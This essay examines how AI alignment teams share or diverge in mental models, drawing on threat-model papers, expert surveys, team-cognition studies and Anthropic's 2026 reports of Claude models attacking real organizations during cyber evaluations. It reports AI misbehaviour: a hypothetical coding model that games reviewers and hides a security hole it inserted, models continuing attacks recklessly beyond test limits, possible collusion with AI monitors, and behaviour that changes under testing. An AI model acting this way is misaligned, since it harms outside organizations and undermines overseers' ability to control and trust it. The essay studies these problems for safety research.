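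Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tells one such story in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A coding model earns a reward whenever its code is deployed. Reviewers miss subtle faults, so the model learns to get code deployed rather than to write what people want. Its developers come to trust it and let it run experiments without checking every change. The model then inserts a security hole that lets it add more code without review, and hides the hole because people would close it.

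Each step depends on a condition being true, and each condition suggests a kind of research. The pairings in the table are illustrative, but the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic have between them proposed work of each kind.

| What happens | What has to be true | What researchers can study now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learns to get code approved | Reviewers make errors that a model can learn to exploit | Whether AI assistance helps reviewers catch more faults |
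| It keeps pursuing that aim when its job changes | It can plan towards a goal in situations unlike its training | Which situations training has to cover for the intended goal to carry over |
| It hides the security hole | It knows that people would object | Whether its internal computations reveal what it is hiding |
| The hole works | No other safeguard catches it | Monitoring, and limits on what the model can reach |

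The story fails if any of these conditions is false, so people who accept the whole story can still choose different projects. For example, someone who doubts that reviewers will ever keep up with the model may prefer to work on monitoring.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) shows how to turn the first row into an experiment. It compares the model to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will wrongly mark as correct. To study this today, researchers need a task where they know the right answers. They can then reward a model according to a flawed version of those answers and test whether a proposed method still gets the model to answer correctly.

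Threat models also go out of date. When Dragan began this work in 2015, she worried that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone valued the cards. Language models now know such things. She now worries that a model will know what people want but pursue something else, because developers can't reliably turn that knowledge into the model's goal. A colleague who still held her 2015 view would be working on a different problem, how to teach machines common sense.

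### What Google DeepMind's researchers wrote down

Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, reviewed published threat models and then looked for one that their group at DeepMind could agree on. They asked what would most likely have happened if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. The question leaves out how likely the catastrophe is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% can give the same answer as someone who puts it at 50%.

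The group expected developers to reach very powerful AI by scaling up existing methods, with few fundamental innovations. It traced the danger to two causes. Training may reward behaviour the developers did not want (specification gaming), or a system may keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization). The system then seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal, and hides its aims. The people in charge fail to respond adequately to warning signs.

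Five of the published threat models had much the same outline. Kenton and colleagues concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, although they disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. Sorting the threat models also showed that none of them described goal misgeneralization causing a catastrophe through the interaction of many AI systems.

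In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four sources of harm: people who misuse AI, AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions (misalignment), honest mistakes by AI systems, and the combined effects of many people and systems. Their plan addresses only the first two. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and think addressing the last kind often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

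They also set out four assumptions, with consequences for their research:

- AI capabilities need not stop at the human level, so people will need help from AI to supervise AI.
- Powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030, so the team favours methods that developers can quickly add to the way they train systems now.
- Progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research, so AI may have to take on more safety work as well.
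- Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and effort that go into them, so the team can test its methods as systems improve and postpone planning for much more powerful ones.

A researcher who expected powerful AI in 2060 might prefer to look for theoretical guarantees, which Shah and colleagues think could be more robust but might not be ready in time. One who expected a sudden jump would put little trust in tests on present systems. Both would seem to disagree with the team about methods, but the disagreement would come from their forecasts.

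But published plans are weak evidence of how much teammates agree. *Clarifying AI X-risk* shares five of its eight authors with the 2025 paper, which has thirty, so their similarities partly reflect the same people's views. People writing a consensus document also tend to leave out or soften points they can't agree on.

Anthropic compiled its recommendations in the opposite order, first asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorting the answers into categories. This method preserves individual views, but a reader can't tell how many colleagues would have endorsed a given problem. Anthropic also says the list doesn't describe what the team is working on.

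### Eight colleagues rate the same arguments

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) comes closer to showing the spread of opinion inside a team. Eight members of the team rated 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. The post's summary lists nine arguments that drew the most agreement, four that drew the most disagreement, and sixteen that divided the team.

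Members mostly agreed that AI would not stop at human ability, that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could easily take over, and that there is no reliable test for whether an output is "aligned". They disagreed about whether countries or companies could cooperate to avoid building dangerous AI, whether an AI system's abilities would generalize further than its good behaviour, and whether people could check any output powerful enough to matter. Overall, they agreed more about what could go wrong than about how hard it would be to prevent. Kenton and colleagues also found disagreement across the field about how hard prevention would be.

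The post traces the disputes to a few underlying questions. One is whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they learn to deceive people skilfully. Team members who expect usefulness to come first have good reason to plan on AI assistance, while those who expect deception first have reason to work on detecting it.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the ratings were collected. Several people accepted an argument as worded but doubted that it made catastrophe much more likely, and they had to express both opinions in a single rating. Also, some people rated the original arguments, while others rated short summaries.

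We also can't calculate how similar two members' views were. The team published its ratings anonymously and sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not correspond to a person. Suppose that four of the eight members accept each of two arguments. The sorted rows would look the same whether the team has two camps, with the same four people accepting both arguments, or no camps, with two people accepting both, two only the first, two only the second and two neither.

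### Disagreement across the field

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the research organization FAR.AI. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions.

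People who feared the same thing could still favour different research. Evan Hubinger thought that only interpretability could robustly rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort spent on testing systems from the outside. She thought such tests could get researchers up to 85% of what they needed, whereas interpretability might one day provide all of it, but probably not in time.

When McLean asked about mistakes, four people said many in AI safety do not think enough for themselves and that some defer to a few prominent figures. Eight thought the field was too insular. More may hold these views, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone.

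The sample also probably exaggerates disagreement, because McLean looked for a range of opinions, but it hides some too, because everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organization that several participants criticized. McLean asked people to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, so the interviews are a poor test of the complaint about independent thought. Someone may express an original opinion when asked for one but still defer to others when choosing a project.

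In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research sorts a year of published work into about 70 research agendas and guesses how difficult a version of the alignment problem each is meant for. Adjusting language models by repeatedly correcting their output, for example, is meant for the average case, and Arb estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it, mostly in industry. AI control research, which looks for ways to get useful work from systems that may be trying to sabotage it, is meant for the worst case. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects.

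These labels don't necessarily show what the people involved believe. Rohin Shah is listed under an agenda for the average case, another for a pessimistic case and a third for the worst case. He may think all three cases are possible and want some protection against each, so a field with 70 agendas may have fewer than 70 threat models.

Researchers may also use the word "alignment" for different problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings:

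| Meaning | An AI system is misaligned if |
| --- | --- |
| Task reliability | It doesn't competently do what its users or developers want |
| Social judiciousness | Its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society |
| Takeover avoidance | It works towards harmful outcomes in the world |

These aims can conflict. An AI system that states fewer falsehoods is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, so it counts as an improvement under the first two meanings. But someone concerned about takeover may object that a more competent system is also more dangerous unless its developers add safeguards. Researchers can also disagree about whether a falsehood is misalignment. An invented citation is misalignment in the first sense, but Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake unless the system knew the citation was false.

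This resembles the disagreement between the engineer and the nurse about what a hospital alarm was for. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not count how many researchers use each meaning.

Two surveys help to separate these kinds of disagreement. In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, academia and civil society rate 105 research areas for both importance and tractability. Hubinger and Cotra might rate interpretability similarly for importance but very differently for tractability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys 111 AI experts on what they believe and how familiar they are with safety research, which makes it possible to distinguish people who reject an argument from people who have never encountered it.

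Surveys of individuals from many organizations do not show how much teammates agree. Suppose that half of 40 researchers think deception is the main danger and the other half think misuse is. If they work in ten teams of four and each team is unanimous, every pair of teammates agrees. If every team is evenly split, only two of the six pairs in each team agree. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

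### Whether to recruit people who already agree

A team might be unanimous because it deliberately hired people who agree, and *Field-Building and Deep Models* defends hiring this way. The dialogue has two invented characters, one who wants the alignment field to grow quickly and one who wants it to grow slowly. The second argues that team members must share "deep models" of their problem, meaning a detailed understanding that takes many steps of argument to reach.

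His main analogy is a new company. Its founders make thousands of decisions from their understanding of the product, and an outsider would get many of them wrong without realizing it. He extends this to support staff. A web designer has to understand an organization's aims to know what visitors to its site need, and whoever runs a workshop has to decide whether money is better spent on food or on travel. People can follow an established procedure without knowing the reasons for it, but a new kind of organization doesn't have established procedures yet.

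The other character worries that people who care about AI risk tend to hire people like themselves. He thinks capable outsiders can work out much of the argument on their own, and gives the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an example. The field could then grow by offering such people funding and chances to compare ideas.

As a rough calculation, suppose a capable applicant has a 90% chance of accepting each step of an argument, independently of the others. If a team requires agreement on ten steps, 35% of capable applicants qualify, and if it requires agreement on twenty, only 12% do. Easier cooperation may justify losing good people, but if one of those steps is wrong, the team also rejects every applicant who has noticed the error.

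The company analogy has a weakness too. Founders of successful companies may well have agreed with each other, but founders of failed companies may have as well, and the dialogue does not compare the two groups. It also does not compare alignment teams that recruited for agreement with teams that did not.

The two characters' views are closer than they first appear. The cautious one says that researchers at MIRI particularly want colleagues who understand their models and still disagree. Huber and Lewis would call this cross-understanding, and a team could look for it by asking applicants to explain the team's threat model accurately, whether or not they believe it.

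A reader commenting below the dialogue suggests a different compromise, in which members of each organization think alike but the organizations differ. Each team could then pursue its approach in depth while the field as a whole tried several. This would help only with the beliefs on which organizations differ. If they all require new staff to accept the same ten steps, they will all share any mistake in those steps.

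The field could also narrow without anyone selecting for agreement. *Expert Survey* warns that funders and newcomers who lack guidance may favour the most visible laboratories and popular approaches over less familiar work that might be more useful.

### AI agents on the team

AI agents now do part of the work of research. Two new human colleagues usually arrive with different knowledge and come to think more alike as they work together, whereas two copies of one AI model start with the same lasting knowledge. The copies may still have different situation models if only one has read this morning's test results.

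Copies are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, so consulting more copies helps less than it seems. If ten copies estimate how long a project will take and their errors correlate at 0.8, the typical error of their average will be only 9% smaller than that of a single copy, compared with 68% smaller if the errors were independent. The 0.8 is invented, and the true correlation probably depends on the task and on how differently people instruct the copies. A team could measure it by giving copies questions with known answers.

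Using different models may not remove the problem. Arb's review describes a concern that later models inherit the faults of earlier ones because they learn partly from their output. Anthropic describes experiments in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The stronger model may copy the weaker one's mistakes, but it may also learn to outperform it.

A team could try to compare an agent's mental model with its members' by having the agent rate the same pairs of concepts, but its answers might not be stable enough. Dragan describes asking a model whether, if making people happy were very costly, it would instead do something that only made them think they were happy. The model answered no when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when she asked only for a yes or no. People's answers also depend on wording, but a teammate who reversed a moral judgement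 because nobody asked for reasons would be hard to predict. According to Anthropic, the reasoning a model writes out may also misrepresent how it reached its answer, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the model shares the team's understanding.

Arb's review is a small example of people and AI dividing research between them. The reviewers used language models to help sort more than 3,000 links, giving the models one simple task at a time and watching the results closely. The models systematically missed some relevant work, so people went through the links again by hand. The reviewers also used AI to reorganize their categories to fit the papers, but were not satisfied with the result. They learned what the models did badly, which is part of a good teamwork model, but this knowledge quickly becomes outdated when the next language model has different weaknesses.

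An alignment team has to allow for the possibility that a member may be working against it, which aircrews and infantry sections could largely ignore. Shah and colleagues propose treating a powerful AI system as an untrusted insider, with developers restricting its access and monitoring its actions. If the monitor is another AI system, Anthropic warns that the two might collude. Being able to predict the pilot only makes a navigator better at the job. An AI agent that can predict its human colleagues equally well can help them before they ask, but it can also predict what they are likely to overlook.

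## Which findings apply to which alignment work

An alignment team might have to stop a test that has gone wrong, argue about what its results mean, and plan two years of research. Studies of tasks like these have had different results for each, so advice that suits one may be wrong for another. For example, a team that rehearses until everyone reacts alike may be good at stopping the test but bad at working out what its results mean.

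| Alignment work | Nearest studied task | What the studies suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running evaluations and responding to incidents | Crews and platoons in simulators | Members need similar models of roles, systems and procedure, and should check them against the facts |
| Choosing threat models and reading ambiguous results | Groups answering a question from divided evidence | Members should form and record their views before they talk |
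| Planning research over several years | Simulated researchers choosing between methods | The team should keep several lines of work going |

Applying anything in the last column to alignment teams is an inference. Niler and colleagues list settings in which researchers have studied team cognition, including the military, hospitals, aviation, sport, nuclear power plants, police SWAT teams and space exploration. The list does not include research laboratories.

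### Running evaluations and responding to incidents

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. One person may set up an isolated test environment, another write the instructions for the system, and a third watch the logs. If the system does something unexpected, whoever notices has to know who can stop the run and who else needs to hear about it. Pairs in a flight simulator worked together better when they had similar mental models of their task and of each other's jobs, so similar mental models would probably help evaluation staff too. Swapping jobs for a day and holding a debrief after each round of tests are ways to build them that take little time.

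The comparison with simulators has limits. Most of the crews were students who practised for a few hours in a setting the experimenters had designed and understood. Evaluation work is also slower than flying. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of runs. That schedule is tight but leaves time to ask a colleague a question.

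Accuracy may matter more than it did in the simulators, because evaluation staff can be wrong about their own test environment. They can often check it, because a question such as whether a machine can reach the internet has a definite answer, unlike most questions about threat models.

### The evaluations that reached real organizations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that versions of its AI model, Claude, had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking abilities in environments built by Irregular, and had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected, and the models attacked real systems they found online.

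Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but also says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the review in July. Presumably both thought the environment was sealed, so the misunderstanding may have been about something else, such as which company would make sure of it. Anthropic doesn't say what each side had understood. Irregular says it left internet access open unintentionally, and it plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

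These accounts only partly support calling the incidents a failure of shared understanding. The two companies seem to have agreed on the most important point, that the test environment was sealed, and been wrong. A meeting to confirm that everyone believed this would not have exposed the mistake, but trying to load an outside website from one of the test machines would have.

Irregular made a similar mistake in one test. The name it gave the fictional company that the models were supposed to attack matched a real web domain, which Irregular's background check had missed. Neither company suggests that anyone had thought otherwise.

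The two companies may also have been confused about who was responsible for what. Anthropic says that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. If each left this to the other, their models of teamwork were wrong, as well as their models of the environment. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23. He wrote that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the second question.

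Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would have been a weak safeguard. Anthropic's July review found that 6 of 141,006 runs had reached the three organizations. Staff who read a random 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). A connection test before the evaluation could have protected all three organizations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, sets new rules for the company and its partners, who must verify the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the staff are wrong about the connection, whereas a claim would give the model false information. The same advice would improve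 a handbook for new employees.

Staff also need a common procedure for notifying people outside the team. Anthropic identified the three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular later said one of the scenarios had affected several of its customers, so other companies may have had reason to want the news quickly. Neither company says whether the three days made a difference. In Niler and colleagues' analysis, team cognition predicted performance more strongly in teams that depended heavily on outsiders, as these evaluation teams did.

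The staff's false belief explains only part of what the models did. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and revised its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Researchers had edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had read evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A better shared understanding among the staff could have removed the models' opportunity to act this way, but it would not have corrected their bias or recklessness.

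All of this comes from companies with an interest in how the incidents look. The Record quotes the head of a cybersecurity company calling Irregular's post "full of excuses". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently and may be able to find out what each company thought the other was doing.

### Choosing threat models and reading ambiguous results

When a team has to decide whether a strange result shows deception or a fault in the test, its members need to pool what they know. Groups in the caucus experiment usually failed to do this when the facts were divided among them. An alignment team could therefore ask each member to write down, before the discussion:

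- the explanation they favour and how likely they think it is
- any evidence that their colleagues may not have seen
- a result that would change their mind

The evidence is as important as the opinion, since Ana, Ben and Chloe would all have voted for the worse monitoring tool.

Anthropic's two readings of its incidents show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. In July, the company said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. In one later check, it showed separate copies of the same model individual outputs from the run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as signs of a real system.

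This finding is about an AI model, and people may behave differently. But a team could use the same method by giving the raw results to a colleague who has not yet heard what everyone else thinks.

Evidence can remain ambiguous even when researchers have a lot of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements but concluded that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled.

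The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval describes uncertainty about score growth, but it doesn't show how far METR's researchers differed on other questions, such as how much of the acceleration was due to AI. A group that records each member's estimate before the discussion can publish the range of those estimates along with its conclusion.

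Written predictions also help a team notice surprising results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", which appears to mean reasoning about what a test is looking for. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. After seeing such a result, people can easily persuade themselves that they expected it, unless they wrote down a different prediction.

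The students in the caucus experiment had one discussion about invented candidates, and the experimenters had decided in advance which candidate was best. An alignment team, however, may not learn the right answer for years, so it can't easily count how often recording views has helped. Its members also know one another's specialties and may already ask the right person.

Recording views could do harm if people then feel obliged to defend what they wrote. Anonymous notes would reduce this pressure, but nobody would know whom to ask about unfamiliar evidence.

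### Planning research that may take years

A team with a long agenda could agree too soon and never return to an option it rejected, as some groups did in Zollman's simulations. Someone should therefore keep working on an option that most members doubt, while everyone continues to share results.

The analogy is loose because those simulated researchers chose between two methods with fixed success rates. An alignment team has many options and may have to invent some of them. New AI systems can change how well a method works. Several lines of work also offer little protection if they all depend on the same assumption, a problem that did not arise in the simulations.

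*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for AI safety techniques. Developers increasingly plan to use several techniques at once, so that if one fails, another may still work. Suppose each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%.

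Real techniques probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness matters. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time overall, and there is a 5% chance that an assumption they all rely on is false, which would make them all fail. If their other failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is just over 5%. Adding ten more techniques that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

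Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Five of the techniques are enough to show the pattern:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its output.
- **AI feedback** uses another AI system's ratings, based on written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue before a human judge.
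- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Techniques in use | Conditions that could defeat all of them |
| --- | --- |
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly; models become deceptive early in training; training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave more widely; checking work is not much easier than doing it; behaviour learned in training carries over in dangerous ways |
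| Debate and representation engineering | Behaviour learned in training carries over in dangerous ways |

On this analysis, the three techniques in the first row protect against fewer conditions than the two in the second. A team whose members all assume that checking work is easier than doing it might fund all three and think it had spread its risk. Dung and Mai don't discuss how research teams think, but a shared mental model could plausibly produce a set of projects that fail together in this way.

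The analysis also affects which technique is worth adding. Suppose a team already has one that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 10% of the time, but always together with the first, leaves the chance that both fail at 10%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, reduces that chance to 2%.

These judgements are uncertain. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and don't estimate how likely each condition is. They also leave open whether debate works in practice and can be combined with present training methods. They are inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among AI systems. In their table, they list it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

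Anthropic's incidents show how safeguards can share a weakness. The company says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It then tested several monitors on the incidents. One that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the most worrying incident, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Two safeguards that both rely on a model's account of itself can fail for the same reason, so they provide less protection than two independent ones.

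For measurement, OpenAI uses fixed tests, observations of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. If a model can tell when it is in an artificial situation, results from both the fixed tests and the agents might be misleading. Observations from ordinary use would be less affected.

### A team that grows from 8 to 30

In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe now belong to an alignment team of eight that is about to hire 22 more people. With 30 members, they can't all know how everyone else thinks. The newcomers will also outnumber the people who are supposed to train them by almost three to one.

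The team decides what it wants people to have in common:

| | Examples | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone must know | Who can stop a test and how; which outside systems a test may reach; how to report a problem; how the team defines deception in its current tests | A mistake could do harm before anyone has time to ask |
| Everyone must know who knows | Statistics; interpretability tools; how each partner builds its test environments | Teaching everyone would take too long, and there is usually time to ask |
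| The team leaves in dispute | Which threat model is most likely; whether training against interpretability tools teaches models to hide deception; whether checking work is easier than doing it | Nobody has strong enough evidence to settle it |

Each row needs some upkeep. The team records in the handbook who last tested each fact in the first row, such as "the environment is sealed", and when. It lists two people for each specialty, in case one leaves. It asks newcomers to learn the main positions in each dispute well enough to explain them, whether or not they agree, and names someone to pursue each position.

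On their first morning, before they read the handbook, the newcomers privately rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. They rate every pair within two lists of six concepts, one about the test environment and one about threats, for a total of 30 ratings. The eight existing members do the same exercise, and everyone repeats it three months later. They use codes instead of names so that someone outside the team can match each person's two sets of answers. The existing members' answers show roughly how much ratings change without onboarding.

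Suppose two of the newcomers, Fay and Gus, each start with five links between the concepts about the test environment. Engineers who have inspected the environment judge three of each person's links to be correct, but Fay and Gus share only one link. The handbook also gives five links, only two of which are correct, and after three months both newcomers have learned it perfectly.

| | Before onboarding | After onboarding |
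| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between Fay and Gus | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of each | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Correct links known to at least one of them | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

When Fay and Gus arrived, they together knew all five correct links, and the handbook led them to drop three. Similarity alone would make the onboarding look very successful. The team can discover the loss only because the engineers inspected the environment. If the team had used the handbook as the reference, accuracy would have appeared to rise to 1.00.

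The team has no such reference for the list about threats, but it can find out whether the newcomers, the existing members or both changed their minds by comparing each group's later ratings with the other group's original ones. If only the newcomers' ratings moved closer to the other group's, the newcomers may have adopted the team's views without the team learning what they knew, as in March's simulated organizations.

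Growing agreement on a question the team meant to leave open is also worth looking into, because the newcomers may have heard good arguments or may have learned which answers their colleagues like. The team can't tell which from their ratings, so someone has to ask them for their reasons.

### What disagreement costs

Keeping views separate takes time. If all 30 members spend 15 minutes writing down their opinions before a meeting, the team spends seven and a half hours in total. Doing this every week for 50 weeks takes 375 hours, about a fifth of one person's working year. Writing opinions down first may be worthwhile for choosing which threat model to fund, but hardly for choosing graphing software.

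Slow decisions do more harm when the subject changes quickly. If AI models improve at 1.9 times their earlier rate, a two-year plan has to allow for almost four years of progress at the old pace. METR's 1.9 figure is for one company's benchmark scores, and the rate may not last, but a team that spends six months comparing approaches could find that the models it had in mind are already out of date.

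Pursuing several lines of work also splits the staff into smaller groups. A project that would take all 30 people four months would take a group of ten about a year, assuming the work divides evenly. Three groups may each build similar tools and repeat the same basic experiments. They can save effort by sharing code, but a fault in that code could then cause errors in all three groups' results.

Disagreement within a team also makes things harder for newcomers. Someone who asks what the team thinks is the main danger may get three answers and still not know what to work on. They may take longer to become useful, or mistake a friendly disagreement for a feud. The team can help by separating its decisions from its beliefs. For example, it can give one project most of its computing power for the next three months and say openly that members still disagree about whether the project will work.

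During an incident, the team can't wait for members to resolve their differences. If one person thinks a run is dangerous and another thinks it is harmless, the rule should let the worried person stop it before they argue. Stopping a harmless run may waste a lot of work, but the loss is limited. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so needlessly stopping a similar run would waste at most a day and a half of work.
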